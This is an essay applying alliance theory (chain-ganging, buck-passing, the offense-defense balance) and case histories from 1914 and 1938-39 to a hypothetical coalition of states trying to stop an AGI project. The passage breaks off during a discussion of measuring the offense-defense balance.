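# Chain-ganging or buck-passing: how a coalition restraining AGI would act if AGI is seen as a decisive advantage

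## Two opposite errors in alliances, and a coalition to restrain AGI

Scholars of international relations call two opposite failures of alliances chain-ganging and buck-passing. A state chain-gangs when it binds itself unconditionally to an ally, so that the ally's reckless move drags it into a conflict. A state passes the buck when it leaves others to stop a threat that it shares with them. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, the political scientists Christensen and Snyder (1990) argued that allies chain-gang when they think attack is easy and pass the buck when they think defense is easy.

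Their argument concerns Europe before the two world wars, but it also bears on a newer problem. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have proposed ways for states to keep anyone from building highly advanced AI, particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Some analysts believe that the first state to build AGI could dominate all the others. If the members of a coalition against AGI believed this too, they might let their most aggressive member drag them into a war, or they might leave the fighting to that member. No published study appears to apply the 1990 argument to AGI, so any answer has to be drawn from the alliance literature and the proposals themselves.

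### Why states balance, and how balancing goes wrong

Scholars of international relations call the world of states anarchic, meaning only that no government stands above the states to enforce their promises or rescue them from attack. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued from this that states that want to survive tend to balance, which means that when one of them threatens to dominate, the others arm themselves or join forces against it. They could also bandwagon, which means siding with the strongest or most threatening power, but a state that does so depends on that power for its safety.

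Waltz argued that how well balancing works depends on polarity, the number of great powers in the system. In a bipolar system, such as the Cold War, there are two. Each superpower can survive the loss of any small ally, so it doesn't need to follow one into a disastrous war. It also can't pass the buck, because no small ally could hold off the other superpower. In a multipolar system, which has three or more great powers, Waltz thought that states were prone to both errors.

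Chain-ganging comes from mutual dependence between allies of about equal strength, who need each other to keep a common enemy in check. The defeat of one would leave the other exposed. Both know this, so neither can credibly tell a reckless partner that it will stay out of a war. In Waltz's example, Germany followed Austria-Hungary to war in 1914 because its ally's collapse would have left it alone in the middle of Europe.

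A buck-passer, by contrast, expects someone else to deal with the threat. It may want to avoid the burden, or it may expect to end up relatively stronger after the others have worn each other down. Waltz pointed to the 1930s, when some British and French leaders could hope that Germany and the Soviet Union would check or exhaust each other while their own countries stayed out.

Waltz wanted to show that a system of two great powers is more stable than a system of many. For that purpose it hardly mattered which error occurred, but it matters a great deal for predicting what a particular state will do. Christensen and Snyder object that an explanation that can account for any policy and its opposite explains nothing. Planners also need to know which error to expect, because they would loosen the commitments between allies to prevent chain-ganging but tighten them to prevent buck-passing.

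Their remedy was to add one variable, the offense-defense balance, which is how easy attacking and conquering is compared with defending. If leaders expect attackers to win quickly, they have to help an ally under attack at once and in full, because it may be defeated within weeks. If they expect defenders to hold, they can wait. Christensen and Snyder emphasize what leaders believe because, in their reading, soldiers and policymakers had the balance almost exactly wrong before both wars.

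### The ally's dilemma

Glenn Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described much the same problem from the position of a single state deciding how firmly to back a partner. (He is not the Jack Snyder of the 1990 article.) He distinguished two fears, crediting the pair to Michael Mandelbaum's *The Nuclear Revolution* (1981). Abandonment is the fear that an ally will leave or withhold support, so that the state has to fight alone, and entrapment is the fear of being drawn into the ally's fight. Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, define entrapment as involvement in an ally's conflict in which a state has only a partial interest, or none. Partial interest matters here because states can agree that a threat is real and still disagree about whether it is worth a war this month.

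A state cannot reduce the risks of abandonment and entrapment with the same move. A firmer commitment makes abandonment less likely, since the ally has less reason to look elsewhere, but it makes entrapment more likely, since an ally that can count on help has less reason to be careful. A looser commitment gives the state some power to restrain its ally, because it can threaten to stay out, but an ally that doubts the alliance may leave it.

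The adversary may also hear what a state tells its ally. Glenn Snyder noted that a weak and ambiguous commitment gives a state bargaining power over its ally, whereas a firm and explicit one gives it leverage over the adversary. A government may therefore have to try to restrain its ally without alienating it and deter its adversary without provoking it, using messages that both may read. Historians still disagree about whether the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, could have averted war in 1914 by taking a clear stance one way or the other.

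In these terms, a chain gang forms when states fear abandonment much more than entrapment. Buck-passing takes more than the reverse, because a buck-passer wants to stay out of the fight and also counts on someone else to win it, or at least to do enough damage that the winner poses less of a threat. A state that feared entrapment without that hope would be in a much more difficult position.

Snyder explicitly assumed in his model that no state is aggressive but none can be sure of the others' intentions, that the states are roughly equal in strength, and that war moves too fast for anyone to form an alliance after it starts. He thought the last assumption had held since about 1870. It would also carry over most easily to AGI, if AI progress were so fast that a state that waited for proof of a rival's lead had no time left to find partners. Rough equality is harder to assume, because the likely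 members of any coalition against AGI are unequal in military power and in control over advanced computer chips.

Peh and colleagues argue that a weak ally can fear both entrapment and abandonment, because it has little control over its partner but still lives with the consequences of what the partner does. The usual view is that strong allies worry about entrapment and weak ones about abandonment. Yet Japan, which hosted American bases in the late 1950s, feared that they would pull it into an American conflict with the Soviet Union or China. Peh and colleagues studied South Korea in three nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea, in 1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18. On their account, South Korea stayed in the alliance but did not simply follow Washington. It used alliance meetings to argue for milder measures, sought support from other countries, and offered inducements to the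 North. A state with a reckless partner can therefore try to change the partner's mind, if there is time.

### AGI, decisive advantage and restraint

Definitions of AGI differ slightly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as proficiently as the most competent humans, and they report that a few writers think AI already does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is their main concern, but they want to halt progress before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research, since such a system might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years.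 A coalition that wants to prevent superintelligence therefore has a strong reason to stop AGI too. It may also have trouble agreeing on when a project has reached AGI, because experts disagree about whether anyone has done so yet.

A decisive advantage is a lead that lets its holder impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. A state that could win one war, or that led for a year before spies and imitators caught up, would pose the same kind of danger that great powers always have. But a lasting advantage over everyone could, as Rendall and colleagues put it, take international relations from anarchy to hierarchy. States that had failed to balance in time would then have no second chance to do so.

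It is disputed whether AGI would confer such a lead, but the coalition's behavior depends primarily on what its members believe, as it did for the allies of 1914.

States might also want to stop a rival's AI program because the rival could lose control of what it builds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 survey of strategies, lists both fear of the rival's strategic advantage and fear of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, as motives for sabotage. A government that fears only the rival's victory might hope to make terms with the winner, but one that fears nobody will control the AI has nothing to gain by siding with the rival.

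A restraint coalition, as the term is used from here on, consists of states that agree to stop the development of AGI or superintelligence, by members and outsiders, through pressure or force. The target project is the AI program that they are trying to stop. Existing proposals differ mainly in who does the restraining:

- Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe mutual deterrence by threatened sabotage, in which each power holds back because it expects rivals to disable any project that comes close to dominance.
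- Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, propose a treaty led by the United States and China, with limits on AI training, inspections, and disruption of forbidden projects if milder pressure fails.
- A pact of middle powers, states with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot compete alone at the AI frontier, would try to deter everyone from building superintelligence, the superpowers included.

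Mutual sabotage is a coalition only in a loose sense, since the powers need not agree on anything except refusing to let another get ahead. But it raises the same problem once several states feel threatened by one project and each can see that the others do too.

None of these designs requires the members to like each other. MIRI's *The Coalition* cites enemies who joined forces against a worse one. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran fought on the same side in Iraq against the Islamic State. In a separate post, MIRI argues that membership doesn't have to be universal either, because a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could restrain countries that never joined. The historical cases are decent evidence that a common threat can get rivals into a coalition.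 Chain-ganging and buck-passing differ on a separate matter, which is who does the fighting once the rivals have joined and who decides when it starts.

### Five states and project X

Suppose five states, A to E, have formed a restraint coalition. A sixth state runs project X, and all five members believe that X is months from AGI and that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage. State A wants to launch a preventive attack, meaning force used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The attack could be anything from a cyberattack to the bombing of data centers. The coalition's agreement commits every member to stopping X, but it does not specify who must act or when.

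B, C, D and E each have three options. They can join A's attack at once, even if they think it premature. They can contribute little or nothing and hope that A succeeds. Or they can side with X, hoping that its owner will treat early friends well after it has won.

A's eagerness is plausible, but not a safe prediction. Rendall and colleagues observe that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have gone to preventive war before. They doubt that leaders would readily do so over AI, because many may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. They still think a government might take the risk, especially if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The example assumes that governments see AGI as a decisive advantage, but it keeps the danger of retaliation.

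The question is whether belief in a decisive advantage makes B, C, D and E follow A or wait for A to do the work.

The belief that AGI would be a decisive advantage appears to push coalition members toward both errors. If X's success would mean permanent subjection, B has a strong reason to help A attack rather than let the attack fail. But A faces permanent subjection too, so B may conclude that A will attack whatever B does, and that B can keep its forces at home and avoid making its cities targets. C, D and E can each reason the same way. Even very high stakes therefore do not, on their own, determine whether members will join the attack or leave it to others.

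The 1990 theory offers a way to settle it, but Christensen and Snyder developed it to explain wars between armies. They had in mind great powers that could invade one another, on a map they compare to a checkerboard, where a state's neighbor is often its enemy and the power on the enemy's other side is its natural friend. They build this condition into their central claim, which they assert "at least" for the geography of Europe before the two world wars. They also call their predictions probabilistic, because other influences on alliances rarely stay constant.

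Project X does not fit that picture well, because its data centers may lie an ocean away from every member of the coalition, and an attack on them need not involve conquering anything. The allies' motive is a larger mismatch. Germany backed Austria-Hungary because it needed Austria-Hungary to survive, whereas B needs X to fail and may not much care whether A comes out of the attack intact. For the theory to predict that B will chain itself to A, A's defeat would have to deprive B of something that B could keep only by joining the attack at once.

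## How Christensen and Snyder explain 1914 and 1938–39

In 1914 and again in 1938, Germany threatened to dominate Eastern Europe and so overturn the balance among the great powers. Much the same powers stood to lose both times. In 1914 France and Russia each committed its full strength to the war at once, partly to save the other, but in 1938 and 1939 France, Britain and the Soviet Union each tried to leave the job of stopping Germany to others. Europe was multipolar in both periods, so polarity alone cannot explain the difference.

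The political scientist Barry Posen had suggested an answer in a single paragraph of *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984). Leaders before the First World War thought attackers had the advantage, while leaders before the Second thought defenders did. Christensen and Snyder set out to explain why that belief should determine which error states make, and then checked the explanation country by country.

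### Adding vulnerability, then belief

Christensen and Snyder took the missing variable from Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, the problem that measures one state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. The dilemma is milder when weapons and terrain favor the defender and severe when they make conquest easy, because an army that can protect its own country can then also overrun a neighbor.

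Christensen and Snyder thought Waltz's and Jervis's theories fitted together because both trace instability to vulnerability. Waltz argued that superpowers are hard to hurt because they are much larger and more self-sufficient than other states. In Jervis's theory, a sea or strong fortifications can also protect a state of ordinary size from its enemies. No state in a multipolar system has a superpower's size to protect it, so states depend much more on geography and technology for their safety.

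Christensen and Snyder would have preferred not to make their second addition, using the balance as leaders perceived it, but the real balance predicts the wrong error in both cases. Conditions in 1914 favored the defender, which should have led to buck-passing, and conditions in the late 1930s were much better for the attacker, which should have led to chain-ganging. They traced leaders' mistaken perceptions to the lessons of the last major war and to how firmly civilians controlled the military.

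The theory relies on perceptions, so anyone who wants to use it has to find out what leaders believe and can't infer it from the weapons. But this also makes the theory easier to apply to AGI, because even before anyone has built AGI, one can study what governments expect a rival's AGI to do.

Combining polarity with the perceived balance gives four cases:

| | Leaders think defense has the advantage | Leaders think offense has the advantage |
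|---|---|---|
| **Multipolar system** | Buck-passing | Chain-ganging |
| **Bipolar system** | Neither error | Neither error |

The bottom row follows from Waltz's claim that superpowers do not depend on their allies for survival. Christensen and Snyder conclude that a superpower should defend a small ally only in proportion to how much losing the ally would harm it, which is never very much. They concede that the superpowers sometimes did far more than this during the Cold War, and blame domestic politics or mistaken ideas. They think having only two great powers reduces the pressure toward either error, but governments can still make these errors for other reasons.

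### What leaders expect a war to look like

Leaders who expect a quick war commit themselves in advance to an essential ally, largely regardless of who starts the fighting. If they expect a slow war with heavy losses, they can count on the ally to fight the aggressor to a standstill, or at least to weaken it.

An invented example shows how much the ease of attack matters. Suppose an aggressor has a strength of 3 and two allies have a strength of 2 each. Together the allies are stronger than the aggressor, by 4 to 3, but the aggressor has an advantage of 1.5 to 1 over either ally alone.

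If an attacker needs an advantage of only 1.5 to 1 to win, the aggressor can conquer one ally, take over its resources, and turn on the other with an advantage of 5 to 2. The second ally has to fight alongside the first from the start, because it will lose if it waits. But if an attacker needs an advantage of 3 to 1, the first ally can hold out alone. Even if it fell, and the aggressor took over all its strength without losing any of its own, an advantage of 5 to 2 would be too small to conquer the second.

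Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, uses the same two thresholds to explain why a surprise attack gains more when conquest is easy. He says resources are then more cumulative, meaning that a state can use a small conquest to make a larger one. He therefore expects other states to resist even small gains more fiercely. He also argues that leaders who merely believe conquest is easy will behave as if it were.

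James Fearon argued in a 1995 paper, which Van Evera cites, that easy conquest should instead make states more careful, because any war then brings a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera finds the logic sound but says there are very few historical examples of policymakers following it. A member of a restraint coalition might still be more careful for this reason if it expected the owner of project X to retaliate.

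### 1914: helping at once

German planning shaped everyone else's in 1914. Under the Schlieffen Plan, Germany would defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. Christensen and Snyder report that Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the plan, understood how much firepower helped soldiers in trenches and how much railroads helped a country defend its own territory. But he thought that an army could go around trenches, and that a country in the middle of Europe could use railroads to beat its enemies one at a time. Russia's slow mobilization would give Germany time to defeat France first.

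Fear of a French attack influenced the plan even more. An earlier chief of staff, the elder Helmuth von Moltke, had wanted to hold a defensive line against France while making a limited attack on Russia to protect Austria-Hungary. If France did not attack that line, the war might stay in the east. Schlieffen believed the French would break through once most of the German army had gone east, so he wanted to defeat France first.

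As a result, even a limited war in Eastern Europe would immediately become a war among all the continental powers. Germany's war plan also left few German troops facing Russia in the first weeks, which made Germany depend more on Austria-Hungary's army. Germany therefore had to take risks to keep Austria-Hungary strong.

France gave Russia very little support during the 1909 confrontation over Bosnia-Herzegovina, and Russia did the same to France in 1911, during the Franco-German dispute over Morocco. French leaders then decided to tighten the alliance whatever the consequences, because they had come to fear abandonment by Russia more than entrapment in its quarrels. Some even thought a war over the Balkans would be desirable, since Russia would then be certain to take part.

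The French had a chance to show this in November 1912, when Austria-Hungary mobilized part of its army to restrain Serbia. Russia reacted cautiously because it believed Germany was holding Austria-Hungary back, and because an emergency review had found its military supplies too low for a war. The French defense minister, Alexandre Millerand, criticized a Russian military attaché for this weak response. Raymond Poincaré, soon to be president, told the Russian ambassador that "if Russia goes to war, France will also." The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought the Russians had been hoping France would refuse to support them, which would have given them an excuse for their own timidity.

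France was more eager than Russia, even though the quarrel was Russia's, so this episode doesn't fit the usual picture of a chain gang, in which a reckless ally drags a cautious one into war. In the example of project X, the equivalent would be B urging a hesitant A to attack, so that B could be sure of having A on its side.

The French case fits the theory less neatly than the table suggests. Christensen and Snyder attribute the change in French policy mainly to a belief, after 1911, that war with Germany was almost inevitable, and treat the new faith in attack as a further influence. A government that thought war inevitable might want a firm alliance even if it trusted its defenses. Faith in attack better explains why France wanted Russian help so early in the war. In 1910 the French attaché in Berlin wrote that the first battles would very probably decide the campaign by the twentieth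 or thirtieth day after mobilization. So France pressed Russia to attack East Prussia before Russian forces were ready, and offered to pay for the railroads this would require.

Russia provides a better test, because its leaders changed their minds about how fast the war would go and whom Germany would attack first. As late as 1910, the Russian general staff expected Germany to send its main force east if war broke out over the Balkans. Russia had good reason to want French help, yet its officers resisted a tighter alliance. They thought an attack on Germany could succeed only after Russia had finished mobilizing, about two weeks after France, and they saw no need to hurry.

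Within a few years the Russians had come to believe that Germany would almost certainly attack France first. Russia could now have stood aside while Germany and France exhausted each other, and some Russians recommended this. But the general staff had also come to expect that the war in the west would be decided quickly. Its planners feared that Germany would rout the French, force them to make a separate peace, and then be free to turn its whole army on Russia. Russia therefore tied itself more closely to France even as the immediate danger to its own territory fell.

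In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army had fully mobilized, without waiting for the attacking units' supply trains. Germany moved two army corps from the west in response, which may have slightly eased the pressure on France at the battle of the Marne. German forces encircled and destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

Russia attacked early because it feared that the war in the west would be over before it could influence the outcome. Historians have often blamed the disaster on French loans, which supposedly gave France control over Russian strategy, but Christensen and Snyder cite later Soviet archival research that found Russia had not changed its plans in exchange for railroad loans.

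Britain had the same enemy and the same partners, but it limited its commitment. It had the English Channel, its fleet and the resources of an empire to protect it if the balance on the continent shifted. It sought an accommodation with Germany and Austria-Hungary until the very end, and at first it committed only about four divisions on land.

Several British leaders also expected a slower war than their allies did. David Lloyd George predicted in 1912 that a German offensive in France would stall, and that modest British efforts would sustain French morale. Some ministers hoped to win with a naval blockade and as few British soldiers as possible, while France did most of the fighting. Lord Kitchener, who organized the expansion of the army, wanted Britain to have the strongest forces of any belligerent when the time came to make peace. Britain changed this policy decisively only in 1916,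 when France was close to exhaustion and Russia seemed likely to leave the war.

Britain, which Christensen and Snyder call the outlier of 1914, fits their argument well because it was the hardest of the powers to attack and made the most limited commitment. Its behavior also shows that members of one alliance can lean toward opposite errors in the same war. A restraint coalition might divide in the same way, with exposed members tying themselves to A while members that feel safe contribute as little as they can.

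### 1938–39: waiting for someone else

Hitler attacked or intimidated isolated countries one at a time, whereas Schlieffen had planned to defeat all of Europe in one campaign. Christensen and Snyder think his opponents' buck-passing is enough to explain Hitler's approach, because it let him choose the easier option. His own faith in attack mattered less. Even he expected the advance through the Ardennes in May 1940 to bring a limited victory, not the collapse of France.

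Stalin assumed that France and Britain could hold out against Germany for a long time without Soviet help, and that Germany might well fight them first if the Soviet Union looked strong but did nothing to provoke it. In 1925 he had said that if war came, the Soviet Union should be the last to act, so that it could decide the outcome. In March 1939 he warned that he would not take risks for other countries' benefit.

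The Munich crisis of September 1938, in which Hitler demanded part of Czechoslovakia, gave him a chance to apply this strategy. The Soviet government promised to help Czechoslovakia if France did too. Christensen and Snyder think the debate among historians over whether the offer was sincere misses the point, because France had a border with Germany and the Soviet Union did not. If both had kept the promise, French and German armies would have fought in the west, while neutral Poland kept most Soviet troops away from the fighting.

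By the end of 1939 the Soviet Union was in almost the same position as Russia at the end of 1913. War with Germany was likely in the long run, but Germany would almost certainly fight France first. Both times, Russia had reason to delay for two or three years, until it reached its peak strength relative to Germany. Russia attacked at once in 1914, but Stalin waited. Christensen and Snyder attribute the difference to Stalin's greater faith in defense. They think that if he had known Germany could conquer France in a month, he would probably have attacked too, even if he wasn't ready.

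Nikita Khrushchev recalled how surprised Stalin was when France fell in 1940. "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" Stalin asked his colleagues. General D. G. Pavlov had returned from the Spanish Civil War and convinced Stalin that massed tanks could not achieve a rapid breakthrough.

This is the most useful comparison in the article because the country and its geography are nearly the same in both cases, while its leaders' expectations differ. But the evidence for what Stalin thought comes largely from memoirs and biographies. Christensen and Snyder also acknowledge that he overrated the strength of France and Britain themselves, as well as that of defense in general. A leader who thinks France and Britain are very strong can wait for them to win even if he has no view on whether tanks can break through a fortified line.

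France's choices look strange in hindsight, because it passed up a good opportunity to fight Germany in 1938 and then went to war under bad conditions a year later. In September 1938 Czechoslovakia had 34 well-equipped divisions and strong border fortifications. Germany would have needed most of its army and air force to defeat Czechoslovakia, leaving only eight divisions in the west and giving France a seven-to-one advantage there. The Siegfried Line, Germany's western fortifications, had 517 bunkers. A year later it had 11,283, and Germany had 35 divisions available in the west during the Polish campaign, though only seven were first-line.

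The historian Williamson Murray (2014), whose earlier research Christensen and Snyder cite for the military balance, confirms how weak Germany was at the time of Munich. It had three armored divisions, all with obsolete light tanks. A year later it had six, and in May 1940 it attacked France with ten, three of which used Czech tanks seized after Munich. But he doubts that the French would have launched many attacks in 1938, whatever the odds.

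Britain's position was the difference between September 1938 and September 1939. Britain offered no help in a war for Czechoslovakia in 1938, but in 1939 it guaranteed Poland and decided to enlarge its army. French leaders believed that they would lose a long war against Germany alone, but that they could win a defensive one if Britain fully mobilized. They expected Poland to fall with or without their help, but they thought its resistance, followed by the winter, would give them about six months, by which time British troops would have begun to arrive. On this reading, France joined the guarantee to Poland to shift part of the burden of its own defense to Britain.

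The same motive helps to explain a gap in the French defenses. France could have extended the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortresses, to the sea. French leaders preferred to leave the route through Belgium open, because if France could defend itself completely, Britain might have had an excuse not to help.

France therefore passed the buck only in part, and its faith in defense was limited. Its generals slanted their estimates to suit their audience, but Christensen and Snyder still find that the generals really believed France and Britain together could hold Germany as they had in 1914–18.

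Britain tried to find the smallest contribution that would keep the others fighting, and to put off deciding what that was for as long as possible. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, thought French defenses were so strong that Hitler might not attack them, and that a long blockade would wear Germany down. By early 1939 the British chiefs of staff had begun to worry that France might give up without a firm promise of support. Britain raised its commitment slightly, assuming a small force would be enough to encourage the French.

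Christensen and Snyder say that Britain had only four divisions in France by May 1940, which they take as a sign of how little French buck-passing had achieved. But according to *The First Winter*, a chapter of the British official history of the campaign, four divisions had reached the front by mid-October 1939, and there were ten by early May 1940. Another three incomplete divisions were in France mainly to provide labor. Lord Gort, the British commander, reported in a despatch published in The London Gazette (1941) that there had been six divisions at the end of January.

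French buck-passing thus achieved more than Christensen and Snyder suggest, but British policy still looks like limited liability. Britain began with about four divisions, as it had in 1914, and added more over the following months. Murray reports that Britain could have sent only two under-equipped divisions in September 1938, and that Chamberlain resisted a larger army budget until late February 1939.

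A state that passes the buck has to estimate how much the aggressor will gain in the meantime. Murray also describes how Britain failed to do this in 1938. The cabinet discussed the strategic situation almost endlessly, but it never discussed what would happen to that situation if Britain and France gave up Czechoslovakia and then had to fight Germany a year later. One minister, Oliver Stanley, asked about this, but too late for the chiefs of staff to finish a study.

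In one respect, confidence in defense made Britain more willing to act. At Munich, Chamberlain overestimated what German bombers could do to British cities. Afterward he moved spending from bombers to fighters, and during 1939 he came to believe that a German air attack would probably fail. Christensen and Snyder argue that this allowed him to stand by Poland with less fear of immediate casualties. Confidence in French fortifications, by contrast, had let Britain leave the fighting to France, so the effect of a defensive advantage depends partly on whom it protects. Members of a coalition against project X might likewise be more willing to join an attack if they believed they could withstand the retaliation.

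### Ideology, casualties and who is next

The most familiar alternative explanation for why the powers acted differently before the two wars is that France and the Soviet Union could not ally in the 1930s because their ideologies were opposed. Christensen and Snyder reply that republican France and autocratic Russia formed a very tight alliance before 1914. They think the gap between France and the Soviet Union was only a little wider. Some readers may doubt that, but the earlier alliance does show that a deep ideological difference need not prevent cooperation.

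A related argument is that the Soviets could not easily help France because an independent Poland stood between them and Germany. This may well have mattered in 1938, but Stalin still waited after September 1939, when the Soviet Union and Germany shared a border.

The memory of 1914–18 could also have made governments unwilling to accept heavy casualties. Murray explains Munich in a similar way. He thinks the losses of the First World War weighed so heavily on Britain and France that their leaders couldn't believe Hitler would consider war, and that overly gloomy military reports encouraged them to give in.

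Christensen and Snyder accept that the explanation from fear of casualties partly overlaps with their own, because leaders who expect defenders to hold also expect a long and bloody war. But they find two cases that this fear does not explain. Stalin passed the buck although bloodshed evidently did not trouble him. And a French government that cared only about French lives would have refused to guarantee Poland and hoped that Hitler would go on to Ukraine, particularly since it estimated that his main goals were in the east. It instead chose a course that it considered bloodier but safer, because guaranteeing Poland would bring British help.

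A simpler theory is that states join a fight when they expect to be the aggressor's next target, and otherwise leave it to others. Russia's behavior before 1914 is the main evidence against this. Russia kept its distance from France while it thought Germany would attack Russia first, and tied itself to France once it thought Germany would attack France first. Christensen and Snyder conclude that states expecting to be attacked later will help those expected to be attacked sooner, if the latter look vulnerable but could hold out with help. If they are right, a state that project X did not threaten directly might still join an attack on the project if the states in greater danger could not succeed without its help.

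Christensen and Snyder argue that weakness alone doesn't make a state cautious. They are replying to some scholars' claim that France and Britain passed the buck in the 1930s because they had grown weaker relative to Germany. A weak state waits behind its defenses if it thinks they will hold. If it thinks attackers have the advantage, it may try a surprise attack, and a declining state may start a preventive war before its position gets worse.

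Christensen and Snyder are less sure whether leaders in the 1930s avoided tight alliances because they blamed such alliances for the war of 1914. They found little evidence of this, but say it was not a major focus of their research. The possibility deserves more attention, because it would produce the same buck-passing whatever leaders believed about offense and defense. A government today might hesitate to sign an automatic commitment against AGI projects for the same reason, however fast it expected AGI to arrive.

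### Wrong both times

In July 1914 leaders escalated because they thought countries were easy to conquer. They were wrong, so the war dragged on for years. In the 1930s Hitler's opponents thought they had time, and didn't see that quick campaigns against isolated countries could give him the resources to try to take the whole continent. Christensen and Snyder note that by 1941 Germany got 40 percent of its steel from outside its 1937 borders.

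Faith in defense does not always end this badly. In the late 1880s Germany attacked none of its neighbors because each looked too strong to conquer, so it did little harm that they might not have helped one another. In the late 1930s Hitler's opponents had more faith in defense than he did. They would not attack Germany from behind while its army was busy elsewhere, and he was willing to attack isolated countries one after another.

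The danger in the 1930s came from this mismatch between the two sides. A restraint coalition could face a similar danger if its members believed that an AGI project would take years to produce anything dangerous, while the project's owner expected a decisive lead within months. The members would see no need to act yet, and the owner would have a strong reason to continue.

### Where the argument should hold

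The argument depends on rough equality among several great powers and on Europe's checkerboard geography, where a state could often relieve its ally by attacking their common enemy from the other side. Christensen and Snyder warn that it becomes less useful as sea and air power replace armies. They suggest testing it on naval rivalries in the Eastern Mediterranean or East Asia, but do not do so themselves.

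Christensen and Snyder mention other influences that could upset their predictions, including Bismarck's limited aims and diplomatic skill, which may also have helped to keep the peace in the 1880s. They suggest that the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 may have been a case of chain-ganging, again without examining it in detail. Their evidence therefore comes from two wars in one region, the same two that Waltz had already used to illustrate the errors. They fairly describe their case histories as showing that the interpretation is plausible.

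Nuclear weapons can reach any country, whoever its neighbors are, and they make the states that have them very hard to conquer. Christensen and Snyder thought that a world of several nuclear powers might therefore resemble the 1880s, when no one needed to rush to an ally's defense. But they thought that states whose arsenals were small enough for an enemy to destroy might still need allies to deter an attack, and could then chain-gang or pass the buck.

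## Objections to the argument on its own ground

Critics have disputed the logic of Christensen and Snyder's theory, its account of 1914, and the idea that anyone can measure the offense-defense balance. If the theory is wrong about European alliances, it would be a poor guide to how states B, C, D and E would act in a coalition against project X.

### Dragged into war, or willing to fight

Dominic Tierney made the broadest objection in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011). He argued that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed, and that chain-ganging did not cause the outbreak of the First World War, the standard example.

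A student essay on the website E-International Relations quotes his description of how the mechanism is supposed to work. One ally, the hawk, wants war, and the other, the dove, wants peace but can't do without the hawk. Knowing this, the hawk acts recklessly, and the dove "reluctantly follows the hawk over the cliff's edge."

Tierney drew on research into how allies restrain each other. The 1912 crisis may be an example, since Russia believed at the time that Germany was holding Austria-Hungary back. If the Russians were right, Germany's dependence on its ally cannot by itself explain why it did not do the same in July 1914. That month Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support and urged it to move quickly against Serbia, which a state reluctant to go to war would be unlikely to do.

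Other scholars think restraint was much harder than this. The same essay quotes Glenn Snyder's *Alliance Politics* (1997), which held that the great powers considered losing an ally worse than war, and so would not risk alienating one by trying to restrain it.

Christensen and Snyder replied to Tierney in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* (2011). They said he had attributed to them a theory they did not hold, in which states are so tightly tied to their allies that they lose any choice about going to war. They were trying to explain only why wars in Europe spread across the whole continent, not why wars begin.

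The 1990 article mostly supports them. It describes alliances as magnifying local disputes into global ones, which is a claim about how a war grows. But it also says that Germany had to take risks to keep Austria-Hungary strong, and that this made a war in Eastern Europe more likely to break out. How a war starts and how it grows are also hard to separate, because a government deciding whether to start a war will usually consider who would join it.

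The narrower version is easier to defend, but it mainly concerns what B, C, D and E will do once A has attacked project X or is clearly about to, and it offers little basis for predicting whether A will attack. Tierney's emphasis on restraint also suggests that B could act before then, by talking A out of attacking or making its help conditional on A waiting. B would have more influence if A doubted that it could succeed alone.

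### Estimates that suit the policy

Christensen and Snyder's theory can't predict much if leaders choose a policy first and then find a military estimate to justify it. Their own 1990 article contains some of the best evidence that leaders did this.

During the Munich crisis, General Maurice Gamelin, the French chief of staff, told French politicians that an attack on Germany's western fortifications would be "a modernized Somme," bloody and with no chance of a quick result. But he told Neville Chamberlain that a joint French and British offensive would surely succeed, because the fortifications were unfinished and Germany lacked trained reservists and raw materials. Alexander Cadogan, a British official, suspected the French intended a token attack to bring Britain into the war, after which they would retire behind the Maginot Line and wait for a British army.

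Gamelin was also inconsistent about fortifications. He told French politicians that Germany's fortifications, which were only about 5 percent complete, would be very hard to break, but that German troops would easily overrun the elaborate Czech ones. French leaders also stressed how easily Germany could bomb Paris whenever this helped to justify doing nothing without Britain. They could thus cite the strength of either defense or attack, depending on which gave them a reason to wait.

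The British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart is an even clearer case. Christensen and Snyder cite historical research showing that he first decided Britain should limit its commitment to a war on the continent. Only later did he develop his argument that defenders had the advantage in armored warfare, which explained how France could hold off Germany without a large British army.

Christensen and Snyder accept that the wish to pass the buck drove many of the French estimates, though they think the French also had some real faith in defense. They add that policies tended to match leaders' strategic arguments for them, even when those arguments were rationalizations. That match does little to support their case, because a policy will naturally match an argument invented to defend it.

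Some beliefs are harder to explain away. Russian staff officers did not want to attack Germany before they had finished mobilizing, so they had no obvious motive to invent an expectation that France would be defeated quickly, which would require them to attack early. In 1914 they risked an army on that expectation. Stalin's surprise at the fall of France, if Khrushchev remembered it correctly, is also useful evidence, because Stalin gained nothing by showing his colleagues how wrong he had been.

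The least reliable evidence is what a government tells an ally that is asking it for help. If B tells A that project X is still years from AGI, B may believe this or may not want to fight. A would learn more from what B's intelligence services tell their government and from what B spends on preparing for an early AGI.

### Measuring the balance

Christensen and Snyder themselves cite the political scientist Jack Levy, who argued in 1984 that offensive and defensive advantages are too hard to measure for scholars or policymakers to judge with much confidence. This is partly because writers use these terms to mean different things.

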